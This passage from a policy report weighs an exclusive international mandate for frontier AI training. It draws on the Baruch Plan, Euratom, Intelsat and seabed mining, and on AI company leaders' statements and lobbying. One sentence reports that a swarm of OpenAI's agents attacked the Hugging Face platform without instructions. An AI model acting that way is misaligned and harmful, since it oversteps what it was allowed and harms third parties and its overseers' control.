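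Under the plan by Barnard and colleagues, the American production plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, the laboratory at Los Alamos, and the stocks of bombs and explosive material would close, pass to the Authority or acquire counterparts in other countries. The Authority would spread its plants around the world to keep a strategic balance. It could not defend a plant against the host country, but other countries would have similar plants and so would not be helpless if one was seized. The plan would have given the Soviet Union dangerous facilities on its own soil, which Forethought's draft does not offer China.

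The consultants gave less attention to staff and owners. The Authority would hire internationally and give weight to nationality, so the people then working at Hanford were not promised jobs. The consultants postponed the question of how to compensate owners of uranium deposits.

The United States would give up its advantages in stages. It would first tell the other governments enough about the science to discuss the plan. Once the Authority existed, it would receive most of the remaining theory, then the industrial know-how when it was ready to run plants, and finally the design of the bomb. The Authority would take physical control in a similar order, starting with raw materials, then production plants, then explosives. The plan let the United States keep making bombs at first and set no date for stopping. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a capable country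 up to a year on a five-year bomb programme. If the plan collapsed halfway, the plants and bombs would still be in America.

President Truman wanted firmer guarantees. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, he refused any agreement to eliminate American weapons unless it ensured that the Soviet Union could not build its own. He sent the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch's speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept most of the consultants' design, including the Authority's sole right to research atomic explosives, but called for "managerial control or ownership" of the plants rather than ownership alone. National atomic agencies would be subordinate to the Authority wherever its work required this. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system was working and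 the members had agreed on punishments for violations. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape those punishments. Baruch argued that there would be no time for long debates, because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Smith (1946), a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow, summarises his offer as an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. The two sides never agreed on the order. Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, a newspaper report from March 1947, describes Gromyko as still insisting that the United States destroy its bombs before anyone signed a treaty on control.

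His other objections were to the Authority itself. He said that unlimited control by an international body would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs. He also complained that under international management countries would split the profits according to their shares, which is more or less what Forethought proposes for AI. The Soviet Union would not give up its veto, which was its only protection in a United Nations where the Americans could usually find a majority. When the UN's atomic commission voted on 30 December, ten countries supported the plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a report reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan was dead by early 1947, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, and the Soviet Union had been working on its own bomb throughout. It tested one in August 1949.

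Better terms might not have won Soviet agreement. Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. A country that expects to catch up within a few years has little reason to accept permanent second place in exchange for a share of the benefits.

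China's position today is similar in some ways to the Soviet Union's in 1946. If China stopped training while an American company worked for the international body, the company would keep its experience and the American government would keep the models it already had, as it would have kept its bombs in 1946. The order in which each side gave things up would matter to China at least as much as the share of profits. Unlike in 1946, when only the United States had bombs to stop making, both countries could stop large training runs on the same day. Equal control is also easier to imagine now because both countries have advanced programmes. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve larger runs jointly, which comes close to the veto that Gromyko wanted to keep. But it does not create a common developer, so neither country would have to let the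 other help run one.

### An exclusive right that changed little

In a 1957 treaty, six Western European countries gave an international body, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), an exclusive right over atomic materials. The treaty created Euratom and made it the owner of the plutonium and enriched uranium in civilian use in its member states. It also gave a Supply Agency first refusal on nuclear materials produced there and the sole right to conclude supply contracts.

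The same treaty gave whoever lawfully held the material an unlimited right to use and consume it. A German power company could therefore buy fuel, burn it and sell the electricity much as if it had owned the fuel. Buyers and sellers soon began negotiating directly and sending their contracts to the Agency to sign. France bypassed the Agency altogether for some deals, until the European Court of Justice held in 1971 that the rules still applied. The Agency did have some power, and in the 1990s it limited purchases of cheap uranium from the former Soviet Union. The courts upheld that decision when a German operator complained. Euratom's inspectors also keep detailed accounts of civilian material. But the companies stayed in business, and no government closed its national programme because of Euratom's ownership.

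An AI treaty could likewise give the international body ownership of every model above the threshold. The company that trained a model could use it freely but would report to inspectors. Governments might sign such a treaty quite readily, but OpenAI and Anthropic would lose little beyond legal ownership of their weights, and frontier training would continue in as many places as before.

Euratom also did not own nuclear material that a member was processing for defence or had placed in a military establishment, because it owned only material under its inspection and the treaty exempted this military material. France exploded its first atomic bomb in February 1960, about two years after the treaty came into force.

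### Would a military exemption empty the mandate?

Governments would probably ask for an AI treaty to exempt military and national security uses. The European Union's AI Act already leaves out systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A total ban is possible, since the Chemical Weapons Convention has no exemption for armed forces and the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles in 2023. But most armies had decided they could do without chemical weapons, and they are unlikely to decide the same about AI.

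An exemption for training would do the most damage. The same general model can plan supply routes for an army or a supermarket, so the training run might not show which customer it is for. Inspectors would again have to judge a developer's purpose, which the consultants of 1946 wanted to avoid by creating a monopoly. If the United States, China and France each used the exemption, there would be three frontier developers besides the international body, all exempt from its rules and watching one another.

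Forethought's draft has no military clause, but it may give the United States an exemption. The United States could apparently approve training runs outside the international body by itself, so it could allow one for its armed forces, as long as inspectors could confirm that the model was not learning to automate AI research. China would need American consent to do the same, even if it were a member.

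A narrower exemption would let armed forces run and adapt the body's models in closed facilities but not train large ones. This would preserve the body's monopoly on training if members agreed to supply one another's armies, which seems doubtful between the United States and China. Inspectors could help enforce the exemption without entering the facilities, by limiting the number of chips delivered to each one. At the speeds used earlier in this report, 10,000 H100 chips would need more than three years of continuous work to reach Forethought's threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP, and could do little else for the army during that time. They would need only about 28 hours to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold that Hausenloy and colleagues suggest. A cap on chips would therefore work tolerably well with the higher threshold but hardly at all with the lower one.

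If the treaty exempted training for the armed forces, Anthropic or OpenAI could keep its best team together as a defence contractor. Contracts of $200 million would not sustain a frontier developer, but a government that wanted its own military models could pay far more. Its defence ministry would also have a strong interest in protecting the company from the treaty.

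## Would the companies resist, and what could win their consent?

A defence ministry would be a useful ally for a company facing closure, but the companies could also do a great deal to resist on their own. No government has yet offered to take over their frontier work, so nobody knows how they would respond. The best evidence is their leaders' promises and statements, and their political spending.

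### Promises and remarks

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a promise that sounds close to consent. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

An international body would not meet this condition at first, because it would have no models and so could not be close to AGI. It might meet it a few years later, but OpenAI would presumably still decide whether the body shared its values. The charter also commits OpenAI only to assisting, which is much less than handing over weights or shares.

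The promise in OpenAI's charter may have lapsed anyway. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed it among several safeguards meant to keep the company's incentives in line with a good outcome. Another was a cap on shareholders' returns, which the reorganisation of October 2025 removed. In *Our principles*, Sam Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, leaves out the promise and instead expects periods when the company will have to work with governments, international agencies and other developers before it goes further. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) also notes the omission. OpenAI still had the charter on its website in June 2026, so whether the promise still stands is unclear.

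Company leaders have sometimes sounded more willing than this. In May 2023 Altman and two colleagues suggested that major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in early 2025 that he favoured a CERN for AGI, an international research collaboration at the frontier. Neither Altman nor Hassabis promised to stop competing with such a project.

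In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an interviewer that he had always found it strange for a private company to build AI. When asked if he would give it up to the government, he answered, "To the right combination of governments" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). But he then said he didn't know about handing it over, and that he had in mind oversight or joint governance by elected governments. He worried that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could, so a body in which the United States held most of the votes might not satisfy him.

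Altman seemed further from consent the following month. Infostart's *Manipuláció és megtévesztés* (2026) reports that he rejected the idea that one San Francisco laboratory should hold the technology and hand out its benefits to avoid the risks. He was contrasting OpenAI with Anthropic, but his objection would apply to an international body too. According to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на OpenAI*, he would accept some hacking, fraud and misuse in exchange for wide access, but not the gravest outcomes, such as humanity losing control of AI. Since an exclusive mandate is mainly meant to prevent those outcomes, he might consent to one, but only if someone convinced him that the danger was real and that nothing milder would work.

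### Slowing down is not the same as being replaced

The companies' recent support for slowing down is not support for a mandate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with government help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer without instructions to do so.

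Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If everyone slows down together, the leaders keep their lead. By the earlier estimate, about $1.2 trillion of Anthropic's offer price depends on models it has not yet built. At a discount rate of 10%, delaying all the income from those models by a year would cut its present value by about $110 billion, while a mandate without compensation would wipe out all $1.2 trillion.

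Amodei took a firmer position in November, when he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He said, however, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposed legislation with five elements, including tests, audits and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. All five assume that private companies will go on training frontier models.

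His rivals agreed to even less. Altman said he too wanted to pace frontier development and would admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the essay, then added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Hassabis was also supportive, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter also asked for the means to slow down, but did not offer to give up their employers' business.

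Critics doubt that the companies should be setting the terms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that when Amodei called for the race to slow down, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself. Neither criticism shows that Amodei is insincere, but they suggest that a company can sincerely want a slower industry and still fight a treaty that would shut it out.

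### How the companies could resist

The companies already spend heavily on American politics. Leading the Future, a campaign group that wants light federal rules in place of state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved closer on regulation. 24 Chasa reports that OpenAI now supports stricter state safety laws and a bill in the House of Representatives that would have independent experts assess the leading companies' systems. An exclusive mandate would probably unite the two companies in opposition, because both would lose their main business.

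The AI industry's lobbying has a mixed record. California's governor vetoed a safety bill in September 2024 after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. But in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI laws that much of the industry had wanted. A treaty would be easier to stop than an ordinary bill because it needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 opponents would be enough to block it. A president could avoid the two-thirds requirement by asking both houses of Congress to approve the agreement as an ordinary statute, but the companies could then lobby the House too.

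Bostrom says defence contractors protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading their factories across important political districts. AI companies could copy the first two methods, but they employ few people for their size and may get the blame when AI replaces workers elsewhere. He thinks AI companies might become more tempting targets for nationalisation than defence firms, especially if their profits became enormous.

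Lawsuits would mainly delay the ban, since the companies would probably lose a challenge to the ban itself, though they would have a stronger case over their model weights. Anthropic has already sued the government, in March 2026, after the Trump administration labelled it a supply-chain risk in the dispute over military use of Claude. Even a temporary injunction could let a company finish a training run that would otherwise be illegal, and the better model would strengthen its position in negotiations.

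Moving abroad would be hard for a company. It could copy its weights to another country in hours, and in May 2025 the American government dropped a rule that would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of the most advanced models. But the company would still need chips, power and staff, and Congress could forbid its American researchers to do frontier work anywhere. Reincorporating abroad would not free a company from American law if its offices and people stayed in California. Moving would work only if a country with large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates, refused to sign the treaty, and it would work best before the treaty existed.

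The companies would also appeal to competition with China. Amodei told CBS News that other countries, including authoritarian ones, would build the technology if the United States banned it. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants any slowdown to come with restrictions on China's access to chips, so that China cannot overtake. President Trump already accepts this argument, and rejected the September proposal with the remark that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto quotes China's Global Times, which treated the essay as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The argument would be much weaker if China signed the treaty, but the companies could then say that China would cheat.

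The companies' strongest protection may be how many others depend on them. An 80% fall from the offer price would cut the value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic by about $176 billion and Google's by about $164 billion. Suppliers have also built data centres relying on Anthropic's promises to pay. Legislators would hear from these firms, and from the pension funds that own shares in them, before they heard from the international body.

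Governments could become dependent in the same way. In June 2026 Trump talked about making Americans partners in the AI companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared his position to that of the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that he later answered "I might" when asked about buying shares, and that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5%. That stake would be worth about $62 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation. A government with such a stake would lose money by signing a mandate. It might also gain little control over the companies, because its model for these deals is its 2025 purchase of nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel, which brought it no board seat.

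### Bostrom's alternative

Bostrom would use this dependence to govern AI. His open global investment model is the main alternative to an exclusive mandate, because it leaves frontier development to companies and tries to change who owns them. One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by their host government. People and governments everywhere could buy shares, including the host country's rivals. In 2025 Bostrom thought the existing industry already roughly fitted the model, and Anthropic's stock-market listing has since brought the industry closer to it.

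In his fullest example, a single American company sells three classes of share with equal rights to profit but one, ten or 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The company might reserve the other two classes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with some of the 1,000-vote shares going to founders. No country could hold more than a set proportion, perhaps 20%. Ideally, charities that aim to benefit humanity would also own a large block.

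The American government would keep its power to regulate. It could block a dangerous product, vet staff, or stop the development of more advanced models until the company met safety standards. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom wants these promises written into laws and treaties if possible. They would add to the protection the company gets from spreading its assets across several countries.

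Foreign governments might jointly have the power to shut down the American data centres. Suppose nine countries each send a regular coded signal, and the machines run only while they receive at least four. At least six countries would have to withhold their signals to stop the machines, and they could do so if they thought that the United States had seized the company. This would give investors a way to resist expropriation without letting one hostile government shut down the project.

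Bostrom argues that incumbents would accept this arrangement sooner than a CERN-like body. The companies' leaders and staff would keep their jobs, and investors would keep their shares. Governments would not have to raise money to build a new developer. Company law and property law already exist, so the arrangement could start immediately, while states might spend years negotiating a treaty. He also doubts that an international project could work as quickly or keep secrets as well as a company.

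Spreading ownership widely is meant to make the promises believable. Politicians or foreign funds with shares in the company would lose money if the government seized it, so they would have a reason to object. Bostrom compares this to multinational firms that bring in prominent local families as partners when they build expensive projects in countries with weak courts. Rival states could also share in the profits, which might make them somewhat less desperate to win the race.

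Bostrom also argues that the model is fairer than nationalisation. On the Gini scale, which runs from 0 (everyone owns the same amount) to 1 (one person owns everything), he puts worldwide share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, owned all of AGI in equal shares, the figure would be about 0.96. This comparison is a weak argument against an international body, because its members could divide the profits by population. Bostrom accepts that a United Nations project could include more people, but he objects that those who hold power and money now would be unlikely to agree to it.

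### Where the model is weakest

Bostrom concedes that China might be more willing to close its own projects in favour of a joint international body than in favour of an American company, even if it could buy as many shares as anyone else. If so, the model would fail to achieve the purpose of an exclusive mandate. He replies that the United States and China are nowhere near giving up their projects for a joint body. If circumstances changed enough to make them willing, he thinks they might also accept a single American company, perhaps because its lead had become so great that competing looked pointless.

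That reply isn't very convincing. A frightening accident could persuade China to stop training without persuading it to trust a company under American law, and the American government could restrict what that company sold abroad. Bostrom himself expects rivals to keep their own programmes for this reason, even if they own shares.

The share classes are another weakness. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the other 99% carried one, the owners of that 1% would have about 91% of the votes. People worldwide could share in the profits while a few founders and governments made the decisions. Anthropic is already partly like this, since the founders' special share outvotes all the others on most matters. Bostrom regrets that poorer countries could buy few shares of any class, but he thinks they would have even less influence over a privately held company or an American state project.

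The protections against seizure could also hinder safety efforts. A government that needed to stop a dangerous model might find copies of it in five countries. Shareholders who opposed nationalisation because it would cost them money would oppose a long halt for the same reason. Bostrom's model keeps the power to order a halt, but it would give a very large group of people an interest in preventing one.

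### One developer or several

The companies' most respectable argument against an exclusive mandate is that it would put too much power in one place. Altman's *Our principles* opposes letting AI "consolidate power in the hands of the few", and Amodei has the same worry about a single government. Research would also be less varied with only one developer. DeepSeek found cheaper ways to train large models partly because it had fewer chips than its American rivals, and a single laboratory might never have had a reason to look for them.

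Bostrom's model could have one company or many, and he gives the case for each. If AGI is simply another general-purpose technology, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. If it brings a serious risk of misaligned superintelligence, a leading developer may need to stop for several months to test its safeguards. It can't easily do that with a less careful rival close behind, whereas a sole developer could stop without being overtaken.

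Hausenloy and colleagues' network of several laboratories could preserve some variety in research, because the body could give each laboratory its own methods and let them check one another's results. But the laboratories would share one budget, and managers under pressure might close the one with the least fashionable ideas. Today an investor can back an idea that every established company has rejected, while a researcher inside a monopoly would have nowhere else to take it.

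Defenders of a mandate can answer worries about concentrated power by replying that frontier AI is already concentrated in a few companies whose founders answer to almost nobody. A treaty could at least require several governments to agree on important decisions. Defenders could also cite Altman's own document, which calls for democratic processes to settle the key questions about AI. Their reply would be good if the voting rules gave no country a majority, but poor if they let the United States run the body alone. Bostrom's model has a different check on power, since the company and its government could each frustrate the other.

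### How Intelsat won over the carriers

The United States once persuaded a powerful industry to accept an international monopoly or near-monopoly. In July 1962 the telephone company AT&T launched Telstar, a communications satellite it had paid for. AT&T and other carriers wanted to own the coming satellite system. Some senators wanted the government to own it because taxpayers had paid for most of the rocket research. They filibustered the satellite bill until the Senate voted to end debate.

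The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 was a compromise that created a private company, Comsat, and reserved up to half of its shares for the carriers. When Comsat sold $200 million of shares in June 1964, AT&T bought about 29% of them for $58 million. The carriers elected six of the fifteen directors, the public shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three.

The carriers also kept most of their business. They still owned the telephone network and the undersea cables, and the American regulator decided in 1966 that Comsat should normally sell its capacity to carriers rather than to their customers. AT&T lost the chance to own the satellites, but it had a large stake in the company that did and earned money on every call the satellites carried.

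Other governments joined in August 1964, when the United States and its first partners signed interim agreements that created Intelsat. Comsat managed the system and started with a 61% share, which could not fall below 50% under the interim terms. Intelsat's first satellite went into service in 1965. The members renegotiated the terms once the system worked. Under the permanent agreement, in force from 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board, and Comsat gradually gave up management. Bostrom notes that members' votes depended on their investment and use, and that each country had one vote in a second chamber.

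Intelsat's monopoly was weak from the beginning. A member that wanted a separate international system had to consult Intelsat and avoid causing it "significant economic harm", but Intelsat could only make recommendations. Satellites used solely for national security were exempt. The Soviet Union did not join in this period and founded its own organisation, Intersputnik, with its allies in 1971. Canada launched a domestic satellite in 1972, and European and Arab countries later set up regional systems. Each of these systems took some traffic that Intelsat might have carried, and Intelsat's members found reasons to accept them.

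The United States, which had created Intelsat's monopoly, eventually opened it to competition. In 1983 a small American company called Orion asked permission to run private satellites across the Atlantic, and in November 1984 President Reagan decided that separate systems were in the national interest. The regulator at first kept them out of ordinary telephone service, which brought in most of Intelsat's revenue. PanAmSat launched the first private international satellite in 1988. The first fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic opened the same year and could carry far more calls than any satellite. Intelsat became a private company in 2001 and bought PanAmSat in 2006.

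Giving the carriers shares did little harm to the exclusive right. AT&T had sold its shares by 1973, long before the monopoly broke down. The damage came from governments keeping the freedom to build other systems. An AI treaty that let members train their own models after consulting the body would have the same flaw, and the companies would know which governments to approach to exploit it.

### The mining company that never mined

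Governments tried a stronger form of international ownership for the deep seabed. In parts of the Pacific, the ocean floor is covered with lumps of rock containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Western mining firms formed consortia in the 1970s to collect them, and in 1978 one consortium brought up several hundred tonnes from a depth of about 5,000 metres. Most developing countries wanted an international authority to do all the mining through its own company, the Enterprise. The industrial countries wanted the authority only to issue licences.

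In 1976 the United States proposed a compromise in which a company applying for a licence would have to survey an area large enough for two mines. The authority would license one half to the company and keep the other for the Enterprise or a developing country. This ended any prospect of the Enterprise having an exclusive right to mine, six years before governments finished the treaty.

The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention adopted this parallel system but gave the Enterprise a good deal of help. States would finance its first mine with loans and guarantees. Mining companies would have to sell it their technology on commercial terms if it couldn't buy equivalent equipment elsewhere. The treaty also limited seabed production, mainly to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

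The negotiators gave special rights to "pioneer investors" to reassure those who had already spent money. A state or company qualified if it had spent at least $30 million on seabed mining before 1983, with a later date for developing countries. It received priority over later applicants for permission to mine, and the exclusive right to explore up to 150,000 square kilometres, about half of which it would give back over eight years. In return, it had to help the Enterprise by training staff and exploring reserved areas.

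The offer divided the industry. India, France, Japan and the Soviet Union registered claims in 1987, through public bodies or state-backed groups. The four Western consortia, which included the American firms, never did. A pioneer needed sponsorship from a state that had signed the convention, and President Reagan had refused to sign. He objected to the production limits, the compulsory sale of technology, and a procedure that could have imposed amendments on the United States without its consent. The companies could instead seek licences under American law. Congress had passed a seabed mining act in 1980, the government issued exploration licences under it in 1984, and eight industrial countries agreed to respect one another's claims.

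When the convention came into force in November 1994, hardly any industrial countries were members. Governments had rewritten the mining rules that July to bring them in. They dropped the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology. States no longer had to finance the Enterprise's first mine, and the Enterprise would begin mining only through joint ventures with other miners. The United States would have a guaranteed seat on the authority's council, and groups of states with similar interests could block the council's decisions.

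These changes won over Germany, Britain, Japan and most other industrial countries. The United States signed the new agreement, but the Senate has never voted on it. Neither the Enterprise nor anyone else opened a mine in international waters in the following three decades, partly because metal prices had made the business unattractive. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under the 1980 law, which Congress had passed as an alternative for companies that didn't want to wait for the authority. A subsidiary of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, applied within days.

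### Which concessions would cost the least?

In both cases, governments offered the companies terms before anyone had a large business to lose. AT&T's $58 million was a small investment for a company of its size, and the seabed miners had no profits. Anthropic's annualized revenue is already about $68 billion. The same kinds of concession might be necessary to win its consent but would probably not be enough.

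Distribution rights would weaken an exclusive mandate the least. The carriers accepted Comsat partly because they kept their customers and could sell what the satellites carried. Anthropic and OpenAI could likewise keep selling their existing models and receive a guaranteed licence to sell the body's new ones. The body alone would still train models above the threshold, but its members would give up some of the profit and some control over who used their models. Forethought's draft allows such licences but makes each depend on a two-thirds vote, a much weaker promise than the carriers had.

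Giving the companies shares in the body would also preserve its exclusive right to develop frontier AI, but as shareholders they would have a reason to press for early and profitable releases. Comsat's carriers had seats on its board as well as shares. Forethought would give corporate investors no votes, so the companies would have little protection if governments later changed the terms. A few seats without a veto might be worth more to them than a slightly larger share of the profits.

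Pioneer rights would be a much larger concession. If every company that had trained a frontier model before a certain date could carry on, the mandate would apply only to newcomers, and the existing companies would be better off than they are today. The date would also cause trouble if companies still had time to qualify. Governments adopted the pioneer rules in April 1982 and gave most investors until the end of the year to reach the minimum spending. AI companies could start several large training runs in that time. A narrower version might let each company finish the run it had already started, under inspection, and then sell the resulting model, so that the exception would end by itself.

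The 1994 changes show the risk of bargaining after the treaty is written. The United States had stayed outside for twelve years, and the other countries gave it nearly everything it had asked for in the hope that it would join. An AI company with a sympathetic government could likewise refuse the first offer and wait for a better one. This would be less likely to work if the treaty could take effect only after the United States and China had both ratified it, because nobody would then be negotiating with a holdout. The companies could still try to persuade either government not to ratify.
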